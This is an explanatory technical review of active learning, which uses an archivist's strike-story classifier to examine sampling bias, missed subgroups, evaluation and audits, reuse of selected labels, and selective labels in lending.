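People usually want a low error rate, which counts every mistake equally. But the error rate is hard to minimise directly, so logistic regression minimises the logistic loss, which is larger for more confident mistakes. The loss is 0.69 for a wrong prediction at the boundary and about 10 for one with a score of 10 on the wrong side. A line fitted to all the data may therefore shift to reduce the loss on a distant cluster, still misclassify that cluster, and make new mistakes elsewhere.

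Uncertainty sampling mostly avoids this because it picks examples near the boundary. Moving the boundary slightly changes the predictions only for examples close to it, so those examples alone determine whether a small move reduces the error rate. If seven in ten stories at the boundary are about strikes, the classifier should move the boundary to accept the stories there. Training does this because every label at the boundary has equal influence, so the seven strike stories outweigh the other three.

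Mussmann and Liang prove this for a version of the method that picks the most uncertain example from a random subset of the pool. Let Z be the error rate and b the density of examples at the boundary. As the subset grows, the expected gradient of the logistic loss on the chosen example approaches

∇Z / (2b),

so on average the loss pushes the classifier in the direction that lowers the error rate. The full result also needs smoothly distributed data and enough regularisation to keep each update small.

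The same reasoning explains why uncertainty sampling gets stuck. The logistic loss of a linear classifier has only one minimum, so training on a given dataset reaches it from any starting point. The error rate can have several local minima, and uncertainty sampling moves toward whichever one is near its seed set. Dasgupta's learner is at a local minimum when it settles inside the mixed group, because its error has to rise before it can fall.

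Mussmann and Liang compared uncertainty sampling with training on all the labels, using 25 real datasets and seed sets of 2 to 7,000 examples. Some runs ended with a lower error than training on the full dataset, but on most datasets the average error was higher for most seed sizes. Larger seed sets improved the results and made them less variable. Mussmann and Liang criticise the common practice of starting with one example per class.

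Their theory may also explain why Lewis and Gale's chosen headlines beat the full training set in six categories. It is compatible with Lewis and Gale's own explanation, since under both, training on everything failed to find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. The theory covers only models whose training loss has a single valley, so it doesn't explain Farquhar and colleagues' finding that the bias can help neural networks.

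### Experiments in which the bias did little harm

Prabhu and colleagues ran 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets with 120,000 to 3.6 million training examples. They compared Naive Bayes, which models how often each word occurs in each class, with FastText, which averages learned word vectors and applies a linear classifier to the average. With FastText, the classes were nearly balanced in single batches and in the final labelled sets.

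The choice of seed set also made little difference to FastText's selections. Each run labelled about 10% or 20% of a dataset, so three random selections of that size would have shared less than 4% of their examples. The FastText runs from different seeds shared 43% to 80%. Runs repeated from the same seed shared only slightly more, 44% to 81%, because FastText's training is partly random. For Naive Bayes, the overlap between seeds ranged from 14% to 90%.

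Prabhu and colleagues also checked whether the loop had found the examples that matter most for the boundary. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary depends only on some of its training examples, called support vectors, which lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. The researchers trained a support vector machine on each of four full datasets and counted how many of its support vectors the loop had selected.

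| Dataset | Support vectors selected by the loop | Support vectors selected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 45% | 21% |
| Yelp reviews (positive or negative) | 57% | 10% |
| Sogou News | 71% | 9% |
| DBPedia | 86% | 10% |

The paper concludes that the selection was biased "in a desirable way", but the table doesn't show which support vectors the loop missed. The 55% it missed on AG News could be scattered among thousands of similar articles, or they could include an entire group of articles.

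These were favourable conditions for active learning. All eight datasets have equally common classes, so the experiments didn't test whether the loop can find a rare one. Prabhu and colleagues also assume that no new classes or groups appear during labelling. The labelling budgets were far larger than the archivist's, and even on the smallest dataset, a full run of 39 batches added 23,400 labels. The results are good evidence that uncertainty sampling doesn't inevitably unbalance the labelled set or depend on its seed, but they provide little evidence about a loop with 1,000 labels and a class that makes up 0.5% of the pool.

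Flesher-Clark (2022) studied imbalance more directly in *Skewed Selective Acquisition*, a Utrecht University thesis that used 15 two-class datasets. The pool's imbalance affected how far the labelled set's class shares drifted more than any other factor did. Uncertainty sampling produced the most class bias and also the best classifiers. Three methods meant to reduce the bias did so but generally performed worse, although hierarchical sampling came close to matching uncertainty sampling. These results show that a low divergence between class shares is a poor goal in itself, but they don't show that the bias caused the better performance.

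Combes and colleagues varied the imbalance in a segmentation task, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to a defect, such as disease on a potato leaf or damage on a steel plate. When 5% of the leaf images in the pool had a defect, about 20% of the images that entropy sampling selected had one. After a fifth of the pool was labelled, entropy sampling had found roughly three quarters of the defective images. Its F1 was 0.34 higher than random sampling's. When every image in the pool had a defect, the advantage was only 0.008. On a third version of the data, made by shrinking the leaf images instead of cutting them up, no method had an advantage by the end.

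The experiment also tested a pool that didn't match the images on which the model would work. When every leaf image in the pool had a defect but only 5% of the test images did, the model's F1 fell by 52% with entropy sampling and 50% with random sampling. The damage therefore came mainly from the pool, and entropy sampling's over-selection of defects added little. Combes and colleagues treated all defects as a single class, so they couldn't tell whether the loop missed a particular kind.

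### Classifiers that learn the wrong class shares

Naive Bayes depended much more on its seed set than FastText did, and on one dataset it did worse than random sampling with some batch sizes. Prabhu and colleagues see this as a difference between traditional and deep models. But FastText is not very deep, and another difference may matter more. Naive Bayes is generative, so it models what the examples in each class look like and how common each class is. A biased sample distorts both estimates. FastText is discriminative, so it models only how the label depends on the example, and biased selection doesn't change that relationship.

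The structural-monitoring study supports this reading. It simulated a structure in four states, from undamaged to critically damaged, and ordered an inspection whenever knowing the state was worth more to the maintenance decision than the inspection cost. Repair decisions were based on a generative classifier, a Gaussian mixture, that used the inspection results. Most inspections took place when the structure had significant but not critical damage, because the decision was hardest then.

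At first the classifier made good decisions after fewer inspections than random sampling needed. Then its decisions slowly got worse, until random sampling led to better ones. The decline was small, but it appeared in the median of 1,000 repetitions. According to the study, the main cause was the class shares, which the mixture model learns from the labelled set. Two discriminative classifiers were much more robust, both in the simulation and on measurements from a real bridge. Giving the mixture model the true class shares, if they were known, would probably have helped too.

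In *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021) prove that such an error can become permanent. Their classifier separates two classes of points on a line. It averages the labelled examples of each class, puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, and then queries a new example exactly at the boundary.

Suppose the correct boundary is at 5 and the seed set has one example of class 1 at 4 and one of class 2 at 8. The learner puts the boundary halfway between them, at 6, and queries there. Most examples at 6 belong to class 2, but the classes overlap and this one belongs to class 1. The average of class 1 rises to 5, and the boundary moves to 6.5. If the next example also belongs to class 1, the average rises to 5.5. Every later query falls between the two averages and pulls them closer together, so the class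 1 average can't fall back below 5.5 and the boundary can never return to 5.

In this model, permanent harm is possible only if the classes overlap. If they don't, an example on the class 2 side of the correct boundary never turns out to belong to class 1, so the correct boundary always stays between the two averages and the learner converges to it. With a finite pool, the learner can recover because it eventually runs out of examples near the boundary, but Penzel and colleagues argue that the problem remains when the budget is small compared with the pool. They also suggest that the problem could help explain poor results with neural networks, but this is less certain because networks don't place the boundary halfway between class averages.

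### Too few labels for the number of features

Bias can also do harm when the classes don't overlap and the classifier is discriminative. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling*, studied logistic regression with fewer labels than features. In their theoretical model, one feature determines the class and the rest are noise. With so few labels, the classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, and it does so partly by using the noise.

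How much it relies on the noise depends on where the labelled examples lie. Let d be the number of features, n the number of labels and M the average distance of the labelled examples from the true boundary. The weight on the noise features, relative to the useful one, grows roughly like

√(d/n) / M.

With 5,000 features and 500 labels, √(d/n) is about 3.2. The ratio of this value to the labelled examples' average distance from the boundary is 1.6 if that distance is 2 units, but 16 if it is 0.2 units. Uncertainty sampling tends to select examples near the boundary, where the useful feature is weakest, so the classifier relies more on noise.

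Better estimates of uncertainty wouldn't solve this. In the experiments, even a rule that measured uncertainty with the true boundary did worse than random sampling at small budgets. Țifrea and colleagues tested 15 real datasets with budgets of up to a quarter of the number of features. On every dataset, random sampling did better over a substantial part of that range, though uncertainty sampling often overtook it later. Mixing random queries into uncertainty sampling didn't remove the pattern. Removing the 25% or 50% of examples closest to the boundary improved uncertainty sampling, as the theory predicts, and so did larger seed sets.

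This harm is temporary, unlike the kind that Penzel and colleagues describe, but an archivist could easily stop labeling before it ends. A classifier with one feature for each of 5,000 words stays in the tested range until it has 1,250 labels. If each story is represented by an embedding of 768 numbers instead, the range ends at 192 labels.

### Uncertainty that labels can't resolve

Uncertainty sampling also wastes labels if the model stays uncertain after seeing them. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, investigated this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They tested eight query rules, including BALD and core-set selection, with five models and four datasets. No rule reliably beat random sampling, even when the seed set held half of the pool.

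To find the reason, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the labels and recorded its confidence in the correct answer at each pass through the data. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence started low and stayed low. They read 100 of these questions and found a few recognisable kinds. Some required reading text in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, several steps of reasoning or information that the question left out. They call these questions collective outliers because the questions resemble one another and differ from the rest of the data.

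The query rules picked many of these questions early and turned to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. A few garbled pages would waste only a few of the archivist's labels. But if a quarter of the archive were, for example, short captions whose subject is clear only from a missing photograph, they could use up most of the labeling budget.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that the model learned least from, active learning became two to three times as efficient. *Why Active Learning Fails*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives the label counts for one model. Before the removal, both uncertainty sampling and random sampling needed 120,000 labels to reach 50% accuracy. Afterwards, uncertainty sampling needed 50,000 and random sampling needed 70,000. Most of the improvement in this case came from the easier pool, since random sampling still needed only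 1.4 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling.

Cleaning a pool this way requires every label in advance, so nobody can do it in a real project. But the archivist can track the model's confidence in the correct label for each story labelled so far. If that confidence stays low for most of the stories from recent batches, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help.

### Conditions that predict harm

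Active learning beats random sampling less often than the older literature suggests. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners*, ran about 1,000 text classification experiments, varying the dataset, batch size, text representation and classifier, and found that active learning helped only in a narrow set of circumstances. But failing to beat random sampling is a milder problem than missing a group, and the two have different causes.

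Overall performance is most at risk when the budget is small compared with the number of features, when the classes overlap heavily, when the model can't learn from the examples it finds uncertain, or when a generative classifier estimates class proportions from the labelled set. The archivist can check for most of these conditions without knowing which groups exist. A rare class makes active learning more attractive, because random sampling works poorly in that case.

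A missed group is harder to predict from overall results. The risk is greatest when the seed set omits the group and the classifier confidently assigns it to the wrong class. Phillips and colleagues used a simulation to show why confidence matters. They placed four clusters at the corners of a square and took the seed set from two opposite corners, which belonged to different classes. The boundary between those two ran diagonally through the other two clusters, so the classifier was uncertain about the omitted groups and soon queried them. Silcock and Löwe's subgroup results show that on real tasks the classifier can either find an omitted group or miss it.

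How much a missed group matters depends on what the classifier is for. An archivist who wants a few hundred strike stories for an exhibition can tolerate a gap that would ruin a study of which professions went on strike. Where bias would be unfair or leave the classifier short-sighted, Flesher-Clark recommends a more representative query rule, such as hierarchical sampling, even if overall performance is slightly lower.

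Materials science has a similar problem, because its databases favour well-known compounds. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, warn that active learning can reinforce this bias, and that a model may do well on the kinds of material it has sampled but fail on unexplored chemistry. They recommend checking both the model's accuracy and how well the labelled data cover the range of materials. They also cite a study in which less accurate models sometimes found more of the promising materials than more accurate ones did.

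For the archivist, a cluster is most worrying when it has few or no labels, the classifier is almost certain about its stories, and the seed set was built from search terms that those stories don't use. Labeling a random sample from that cluster is more useful than labeling one from the whole archive, because a group that is rare in the archive may be common in its own cluster.

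## Testing, stopping and reusing the data

After a few rounds of labelling, the archivist needs to know how good the classifier is and whether to keep labelling. Later, a historian may want to count strikes from the same labels, or a colleague may want to train a newer model on them. All of this is harder because the labelled stories aren't a representative sample of the archive.

### Cross-validation on chosen examples

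Cross-validation is the usual way to test a classifier without collecting more labels. It divides the labelled set into, for example, three parts, trains on two, tests on the third, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. This avoids most of the overfitting bias, because the classifier is never tested on examples it trained on. It doesn't correct sampling bias, because the test examples come from the same unrepresentative set.

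*Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* uses a simple problem to show how the choice of training examples can distort cross-validation. Two equally common classes are normally distributed along a line, with means of −1.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 0 and misclassifies 6.7% of the population. The experiment used 30 labelled examples from two narrow bands, one on each side of the boundary, and varied the bands' distance from it. Cross-validation greatly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the bands were close to the boundary and overestimated it when they were far away.

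For these two curves, the best boundary misclassifies a share 1/(1 + e³ᵈ) of the examples at distance d.

| Distance from the boundary | Error rate at that distance | Multiple of the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.04 |

Uncertainty sampling produces test sets like those in the first two rows. A labelled set drawn mostly from a keyword search may be more like the last two, because the search finds the most obvious strike stories.

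The study also tried four other ways to estimate accuracy without new labels, and none was reliable. One weighted the cross-validation results by the inverse of the query probability. It failed to correct the estimate when the labelled examples were too hard, probably because most of the line had no labelled examples to weight. Another used the classifier's own probabilities and came close to the right answer on the hard examples, but only because the classifier's overconfidence cancelled the error from using examples that were harder than average. This was a single run on one easy dataset, so it shows that the methods can fail but not how often they do.

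### The price of a random test set

A separate random sample avoids the problem, and estimating overall accuracy takes fairly few labels. If the classifier is right about 90% of the time, labeling 400 random items is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. But 99.5% of the archive has nothing to do with strikes, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the classifier finds the 0.5% that does.

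Suppose the archive has 100,000 stories, of which 500 are about strikes. The classifier accepts 400 stories, and 300 of those are about strikes, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Precision is easy to estimate because the archivist has to read at most the 400 accepted stories. To estimate recall to within 10 percentage points, the archivist needs about 100 strike stories found without the help of a classifier or search. A random sample would need about 20,000 stories to contain that many.

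Sampling only the rejected stories helps, but the estimate of recall is still imprecise. The 200 missed strike stories make up 0.2% of the rejected stories, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. If it contains exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the total number missed runs from about 24 to 720. Even if the archivist has checked every accepted story, recall could be anywhere from 29% to 93%.

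### Testing with chosen and weighted examples

Active testing reduces the number of test labels needed by choosing the test examples too. The archivist draws them with unequal query probabilities, favouring stories on which the classifier may be wrong, and corrects the average loss with the same LURE weights that can correct training. The classifier is fixed during testing, so the weights only have to produce a good estimate of its risk. The ideal query probabilities depend on the unknown losses, so a second model has to predict these losses.

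Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add cheap predictions from a third model, the proxy, which might be a large pretrained model. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the proxy on every example in the test pool. Calculate the loss that the classifier would have on each example if the proxy's label were correct, and average these proxy losses over the pool.
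2. For each unlabelled example, predict the size of its adjusted loss, defined below. Draw the next example with probability proportional to that prediction, after mixing in a small share of uniform random choice.
3. Get the true label and calculate the adjusted loss.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then average the adjusted losses with the LURE weights.

The adjusted loss is

ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − R̃),

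where ℓ is the true loss, ℓ̃ is the proxy loss, R̃ is the average proxy loss over the pool and λ sets how far to trust the proxy. The adjustment ℓ̃ − R̃ averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ it can't bias the estimate, however bad the proxy is.

Suppose the proxy disagrees with the classifier on 6% of the stories, which makes R̃ 0.06, and λ is 1.

| Classifier's label | Proxy loss | True loss | Adjusted loss |
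|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the proxy agrees with it | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Wrong, and the proxy disagrees with it | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Wrong, but the proxy agrees with it | 0 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Right, but the proxy disagrees with it | 1 | 0 | −0.94 |

The adjusted loss is 0.06 wherever the proxy is right about whether the classifier erred. It varies only where the proxy is wrong, so a good proxy reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the loss.

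With the best λ and the same query probabilities, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times that of plain LURE, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the proxy adjustment. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 64%. A poor choice of λ can increase the variance. If the true and proxy losses vary on a similar scale, λ = 1 reduces the variance when ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 does so when ρ is above 0.25. The archivist can also estimate λ from the labels as they arrive, which adds a small bias that shrinks as labels accumulate.

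Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four regression datasets and two image collections, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. It nearly always had a lower median squared error than random sampling, plain LURE, or a method that fills in the missing losses with a model's predictions. That last method sometimes did better with very few labels, but its estimate is biased. On Tiny-ImageNet, one of the image collections, the new method with λ = 1 was only about as good as random sampling.

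Plain LURE did worse than random sampling on both image collections. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues think the model predicted the losses poorly, which would have put large weights on the wrong examples. On the datasets they show, the method's confidence intervals were narrower than those for LURE and random sampling, and reached the intended 90% coverage at least as quickly.

The experiments measured average loss and did not test for rare groups. The archivist could define a loss that counts only missed strikes and multiply its average by 100,000 to estimate how many the classifier misses. But if the proxy and the model that predicts the losses both classify stories about doctors' strikes as ordinary hospital news, those stories will have nearly the lowest query probabilities in the pool, and a single test may well include none of them.

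### Why a settled classifier proves little

Most stopping rules are based on signs that the classifier has nothing left to learn. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* describes rules that stop when the classifier's estimated performance reaches a target or levels off, when the remaining examples would barely change the model, when no example in the pool exceeds a set level of uncertainty, or when several classifiers agree.

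A loop that has missed the doctors' strikes can pass all of these tests. If the classifier gives each of 100 such stories a 2% chance of being about a strike, an estimate based on those probabilities would count two strike stories, when all 100 are. These stories also wouldn't keep the loop running under a rule that stops it once no story has more than a 5% estimated chance of being misclassified. Labelling them would seem unlikely to change the model, because the classifier gives a 98% probability to the label it already predicts. Other classifiers trained on the same labels may well make the same predictions, because those labels provide no evidence about these stories.

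These rules are still useful for saving labels. They can also indicate when the current query rule would add little more, and that is a good time to search with new terms or read a random sample.

### What a clean audit rules out

A random audit tests directly for missed stories. The archivist draws n stories at random from those the finished classifier rejects and reads them. As with a random seed set, the chance of finding none is (1 − m)ⁿ, where m is the share of the rejected stories that are about strikes. The largest m that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean audit is

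1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n. In the archivist's case, the classifier has found 300 strike stories and rejected 99,600 stories. The table shows how many strike stories those could still contain after a clean audit, at 95% confidence.

| Stories audited, none about strikes | Highest share that could be strikes | Strike stories that could remain | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 2,900 | 9% |
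| 300 | 1.0% | about 990 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 30 | 91% |

Even if an archivist reads 300 rejected stories and finds no strikes, the classifier could still be missing three quarters of the strike stories. Figures like this are worst cases, and an archivist with good reason to think that strikes are rare can set a tighter limit, though it will depend partly on that assumption. If an audit of n rejected stories finds one strike story, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

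Checking a single suspicious cluster takes a much smaller audit. Suppose 2,000 of the rejected stories are hospital news. If an audit of 100 of them finds no strike stories, the cluster probably contains fewer than 60. If the same 100 labels were spread over all the rejected stories and none were about strikes, there could still be up to 2,900 strike stories among them. The smaller audit gives no information about teachers' or dockers' strikes elsewhere in the archive, so it can supplement a general audit but can't replace one.

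The archivist should also decide the size of the audit in advance and should not keep repeating it until one audit finds no strike stories. If 1% of the rejected stories are about strikes, one audit of 300 has a 5% chance of finding none, but the chance that at least one of ten audits finds none is about 40%. If the archivist retrains the classifier on the audited stories, the new classifier needs a new audit.

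### Measuring the archive from chosen examples

The historian wants to know what share of the archive's stories concern strikes. The share in the labelled set would be far too high, and a count based on the classifier's predictions would include its mistakes. Active inference uses predictions for every story and corrects them with labels for a chosen few. It requires every story to have a known, nonzero probability of being chosen for labelling.

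Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, give a general form of the estimator. For a simple average over n examples, it is

(1/n) Σ [Ŷᵢ + (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) · ξᵢ/πᵢ],

where Ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i, Yᵢ is its true label, πᵢ is its query probability, and ξᵢ is 1 if the annotator labelled it and 0 otherwise. An unlabelled example contributes only its prediction. A labelled one also contributes the prediction's error, multiplied by one over its query probability.

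Take a small archive of 1,000 stories, 40 of which the classifier classifies as strikes. Its predictions are uncertain for 100 stories, including 30 of the 40. The historian gives each uncertain story a 50% chance of being labelled and each of the other 900 a 10% chance. Suppose this produces labels for 50 of the uncertain stories and 90 of the others.

| Errors found | Number | Each counts as | Change to the count |
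|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful stories wrongly called strikes | 5 | −2 | −10 |
| Doubtful strikes missed | 3 | +2 | +6 |
| Confident strikes missed | 1 | +10 | +10 |

The estimate is 40 − 10 + 6 + 10 = 46 strike stories, or 4.6% of the archive. About 15 of the 140 labelled stories, or 11%, would be about strikes.

The estimate is still imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 26 to 66 strike stories. One confident mistake accounts for about 85% of the estimated variance, and if the draw had skipped that story, the estimate would have been 36. To reduce the variance of an average, the historian should query each story with a probability proportional to the typical size of its prediction error. This requires a model whose uncertainty estimates show where its predictions are unreliable.

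Correcting a prediction always trades bias for variance. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests applying only part of the correction when there are many similar quantities to estimate, such as the share of strike stories in each of 200 newspapers. The method applies little of the correction if the estimated biases are small across the newspapers, and most of it if they are large.

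Some quantities depend on pairs of examples, including the AUC, which compares each strike story with each non-strike story. Wang and colleagues show that the best query probabilities for estimating these quantities differ from the best ones for estimating an average. The weights also multiply, so a pair of stories that each had a 10% chance of being labelled counts 100 times. Wang and colleagues limit these weights by drawing part of the sample uniformly. In their experiments, every example kept at least 30% of the query probability it would have had under random sampling. They also divide by the sum of the pairs' weights instead of the number of pairs, which makes the estimate more stable.

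### When the labelling chances are zero or unknown

Active inference, like importance weighting, requires every story to have some chance of being selected, so it doesn't work with a query rule that always picks the top-ranked stories. A collection that began with a keyword search can fail this requirement in two ways, one of which is much easier to fix than the other.

If the archivist used the search only to build the seed set, nobody knows what chance each seed story had of being found. The historian can count the seed stories separately, since their labels are known and need no estimate. The remaining stories still have known query probabilities if later queries were drawn at random from an unfiltered pool.

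If the archivist used the search to filter the pool itself, the excluded stories had no chance of being labelled. If the filter removed a fifth of the strike stories, the historian's estimate for the archive will settle around 0.4% when the true share is 0.5%. Adding labels narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the wrong figure. The only remedy is to label a random sample of the stories the filter excluded, which is possible only if somebody kept them.

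### Passing the labels to another model

Labeled examples usually outlast the model that chose them, and the next model may need different ones. A chosen set is usually considered reusable if the new model learns more from it than from the same number of random examples.

*Active Learning and the Total Cost of Annotation* (Baldridge and Osborne, 2004) reports an early test on parsing. The models chose the correct grammatical analysis of a sentence from an average of 58 candidates. Baldridge and Osborne measured annotation effort by the number of decisions an annotator makes to identify the correct analysis. The table shows how many decisions one of their models required to reach three levels of accuracy, depending on what chose its training sentences. The similarity score is the average correlation between the two models' rankings of the candidates.

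| What chose the sentences | Similarity | Cost of 65% accuracy | Cost of 70% | Cost of 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.00 | 1,160 | 2,530 | 4,780 |
| A related model | 0.84 | 1,660 | 3,760 | 6,840 |
| A weaker, less similar model | 0.65 | 2,650 | 4,870 | 8,260 |
| Random sampling | – | 1,160 | 3,890 | 8,560 |

In every pair tested, training a model on sentences another model had chosen took more labelling effort than training it on sentences it chose itself, by 12% to 128%. Early on, random sentences were often a better use of that effort than sentences chosen by another model, partly because uncertain models choose ambiguous sentences, which take more decisions to label. When Baldridge and Osborne counted every sentence as equal effort, sentences chosen by another model usually beat random ones.

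Later researchers have interpreted the broadest early study, Tomanek and Morik's *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning* (2011), differently. Hu, Mac Namee and Delany's *Active Learning for Text Classification with Reusability* (2015) reports that it found chosen examples to be generally reusable, while van Tulder and Loog's *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) calls its results inconclusive. Both interpretations fit the results, because reuse often worked but no combination of models made it work every time. Examples chosen by one model often worked well for a similar model, and sometimes for a dissimilar one.

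Hu and colleagues' own results were less encouraging when they tested three kinds of text classifier on seven datasets, with 500 labels each. In 21 of the 42 cases where one kind of classifier was trained on examples selected by another, it did worse than when trained on random examples. Most of these cases involved a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each text by comparing it with the most similar labelled ones. When Naive Bayes and a support vector machine were trained on each other's selections, this happened in only three of 14 cases.

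Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network on four text classification datasets. Training a model on examples selected by a different model beat random sampling in 37.5% of comparisons. A model's own selections beat it in only 60.9%, so active learning wasn't very reliable in these experiments even without reuse. Reuse worked much better for named entity recognition, where another model's selections nearly always helped. Lowell and colleagues don't explain why, but the extra labels that come with whole sentences may be useful to the next model.

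Examples selected by one pretrained language model seem to transfer more easily to another. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, tested transfers between BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on four text datasets, with up to 1,500 labels. Over the whole run, 40 of the 72 transfers beat random sampling, 17 did worse and 15 showed no clear difference. When the comparison excluded the first 500 labels, 56 did better and five did worse.

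The query rule made a large difference. Over the whole run, BADGE's selections beat random sampling in 20 of 24 transfers and did worse in 2. Entropy's selections did better in 10 and worse in 11, although they caught up later. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that BADGE samples along the whole decision boundary from the start, while entropy samples one patch at a time, and different models start with different patches. They also found that transfers worked better when the two models would have chosen similar examples in a similar order, but the correlation between mismatch in order and transfer success was weak (−0.11 to −0.38).

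A good score for the selecting model is therefore weak evidence that its data will suit other models. Hahn, Huseljic and colleagues, in *General Reusability*, propose training several different models on the chosen set and averaging their gains over random data. If one model gained 3 points and two others lost 1 and 2, the average would be zero, even if the selecting model had done very well. In their image experiments, also training the selecting model on unlabelled images could make its selections less useful to other models, even though this usually improves its own accuracy.

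### Why weights don't make every set reusable

Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested that importance weights would let chosen examples be reused to train other classifiers, because a weighted set gives unbiased estimates for any classifier. Van Tulder (2012) disputed this in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*. Active learning saves labels by taking fewer examples from some regions than random sampling would, and another model may need detail in those regions. A weight of 10 makes one story about a doctors' strike count as ten, but it doesn't add the words the other nine would have contained.

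His example has four groups on a line, labelled positive, negative, positive and negative from left to right. The outer groups each hold 1% of the population and the inner ones 49% each. A classifier with a single boundary does best with that boundary between the two large groups, although it then misclassifies the small ones. It therefore requests most of its labels near the middle. A more flexible classifier could learn the small groups too, but the chosen set contains few examples of them. In van Tulder and Loog's simulation, the flexible classifier did worse on the weighted selection than on random examples, especially when labels were few.

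Large weights can also do harm directly. In another constructed case, 0.2% of the population were outliers with unexpected labels, scattered in a wide circle. When the selecting model drew from 1,000 examples, the new classifier's error was 3.7% with the weighted selection and 2.3% with random examples. One heavily weighted outlier often caused the higher error. On four more realistic datasets, van Tulder and Loog found that weighted selections were only sometimes reusable. Removing the weights helped in quite a few cases and hurt in others.

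An archivist who expects other people to use the labels should keep the query probabilities and the whole unlabelled pool, so that anyone training a later model can label the examples it lacks. The random test set is also worth keeping separate. Because no model chose its examples, it can be used to test any later classifier on the same archive, provided nobody has trained on it.

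## When the classifier's decisions determine which labels arrive

An archivist who suspects a gap in the labelled set can go back to the archive and label more stories. A lender that may have turned away good borrowers can't check this way, because a loan it never made has no repayment record. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Such data are selectively labelled, meaning past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. A version of the problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises because only patients whom doctors choose to test get a confirmed diagnosis.

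When a classifier makes the decisions, it also determines its next training set. Its feedback is one-sided if the true label arrives only after one of two possible decisions, such as approving a loan.

A query in active learning serves only to gain information, and a poor choice wastes one label. Approving a loan lets a lender learn whether the applicant repays, but it also puts money at risk, so the lender favours applicants who will probably repay over those it would learn most from. Unlike an unqueried example, a rejected applicant doesn't stay in a pool for a later round.

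The unlabelled part can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans. About 46% of the applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum of 660, and none got a loan. Their query probability was zero, so importance weights can't recover what they would have repaid.

### A low score that never gets corrected

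Suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. It estimates each group's repayment rate from all its past loans to that group, and approves every applicant from a group if the estimate is at least 70%. In each round, 200 people apply from each of two groups. The lender's early estimates for both groups are wrong because its early records come from unusual years.

| | Underrated group | Overrated group |
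|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 85% | 50% |
| Estimate at the start | 60% (24 of 40 repaid) | 80% (32 of 40 repaid) |
| Decision in round 1 | Rejects all 200 | Approves all 200, and 100 repay |
| Estimate after round 1 | 60% (24 of 40) | 55% (132 of 240) |
| Decision in rounds 2 to 5 | Rejects all | Rejects all |
| Estimate after round 5 | 60% (24 of 40) | 55% (132 of 240) |

The lender corrects its mistake about the overrated group after one round, when it sees the defaults, but its mistake about the underrated group lasts indefinitely because it rejects those applicants and never sees whether they would have repaid. After five rounds it has turned away 1,000 of them, about 850 of whom would have repaid. Uncertainty sampling would probably have queried a group rated at 60%, but the lender rejects everyone below 70%, however uncertain the estimate is.

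A real credit model works from features, so loans to one kind of applicant can also change the scores of another. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this helps, using simulated applicants based on FICO credit-score data. In the simulation, a new bank approves everyone above an initial cut-off, fits a logistic regression to the repayments, and then approves anyone with a predicted repayment rate above 70%. Initial cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, however much data the bank collected. With more lenient cut-offs, the model extrapolated well enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

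Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a bank that starts out too strict never reaches the best rule if its updates never approve anyone the old rule would have rejected. The proof relies mainly on that condition, but some common learners meet it. These learners change their decisions only after making mistakes on the training data, so if everyone the bank approved has repaid, they leave the cut-off where it is.

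### What it costs to taste apples

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied one-sided feedback in its simplest form. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

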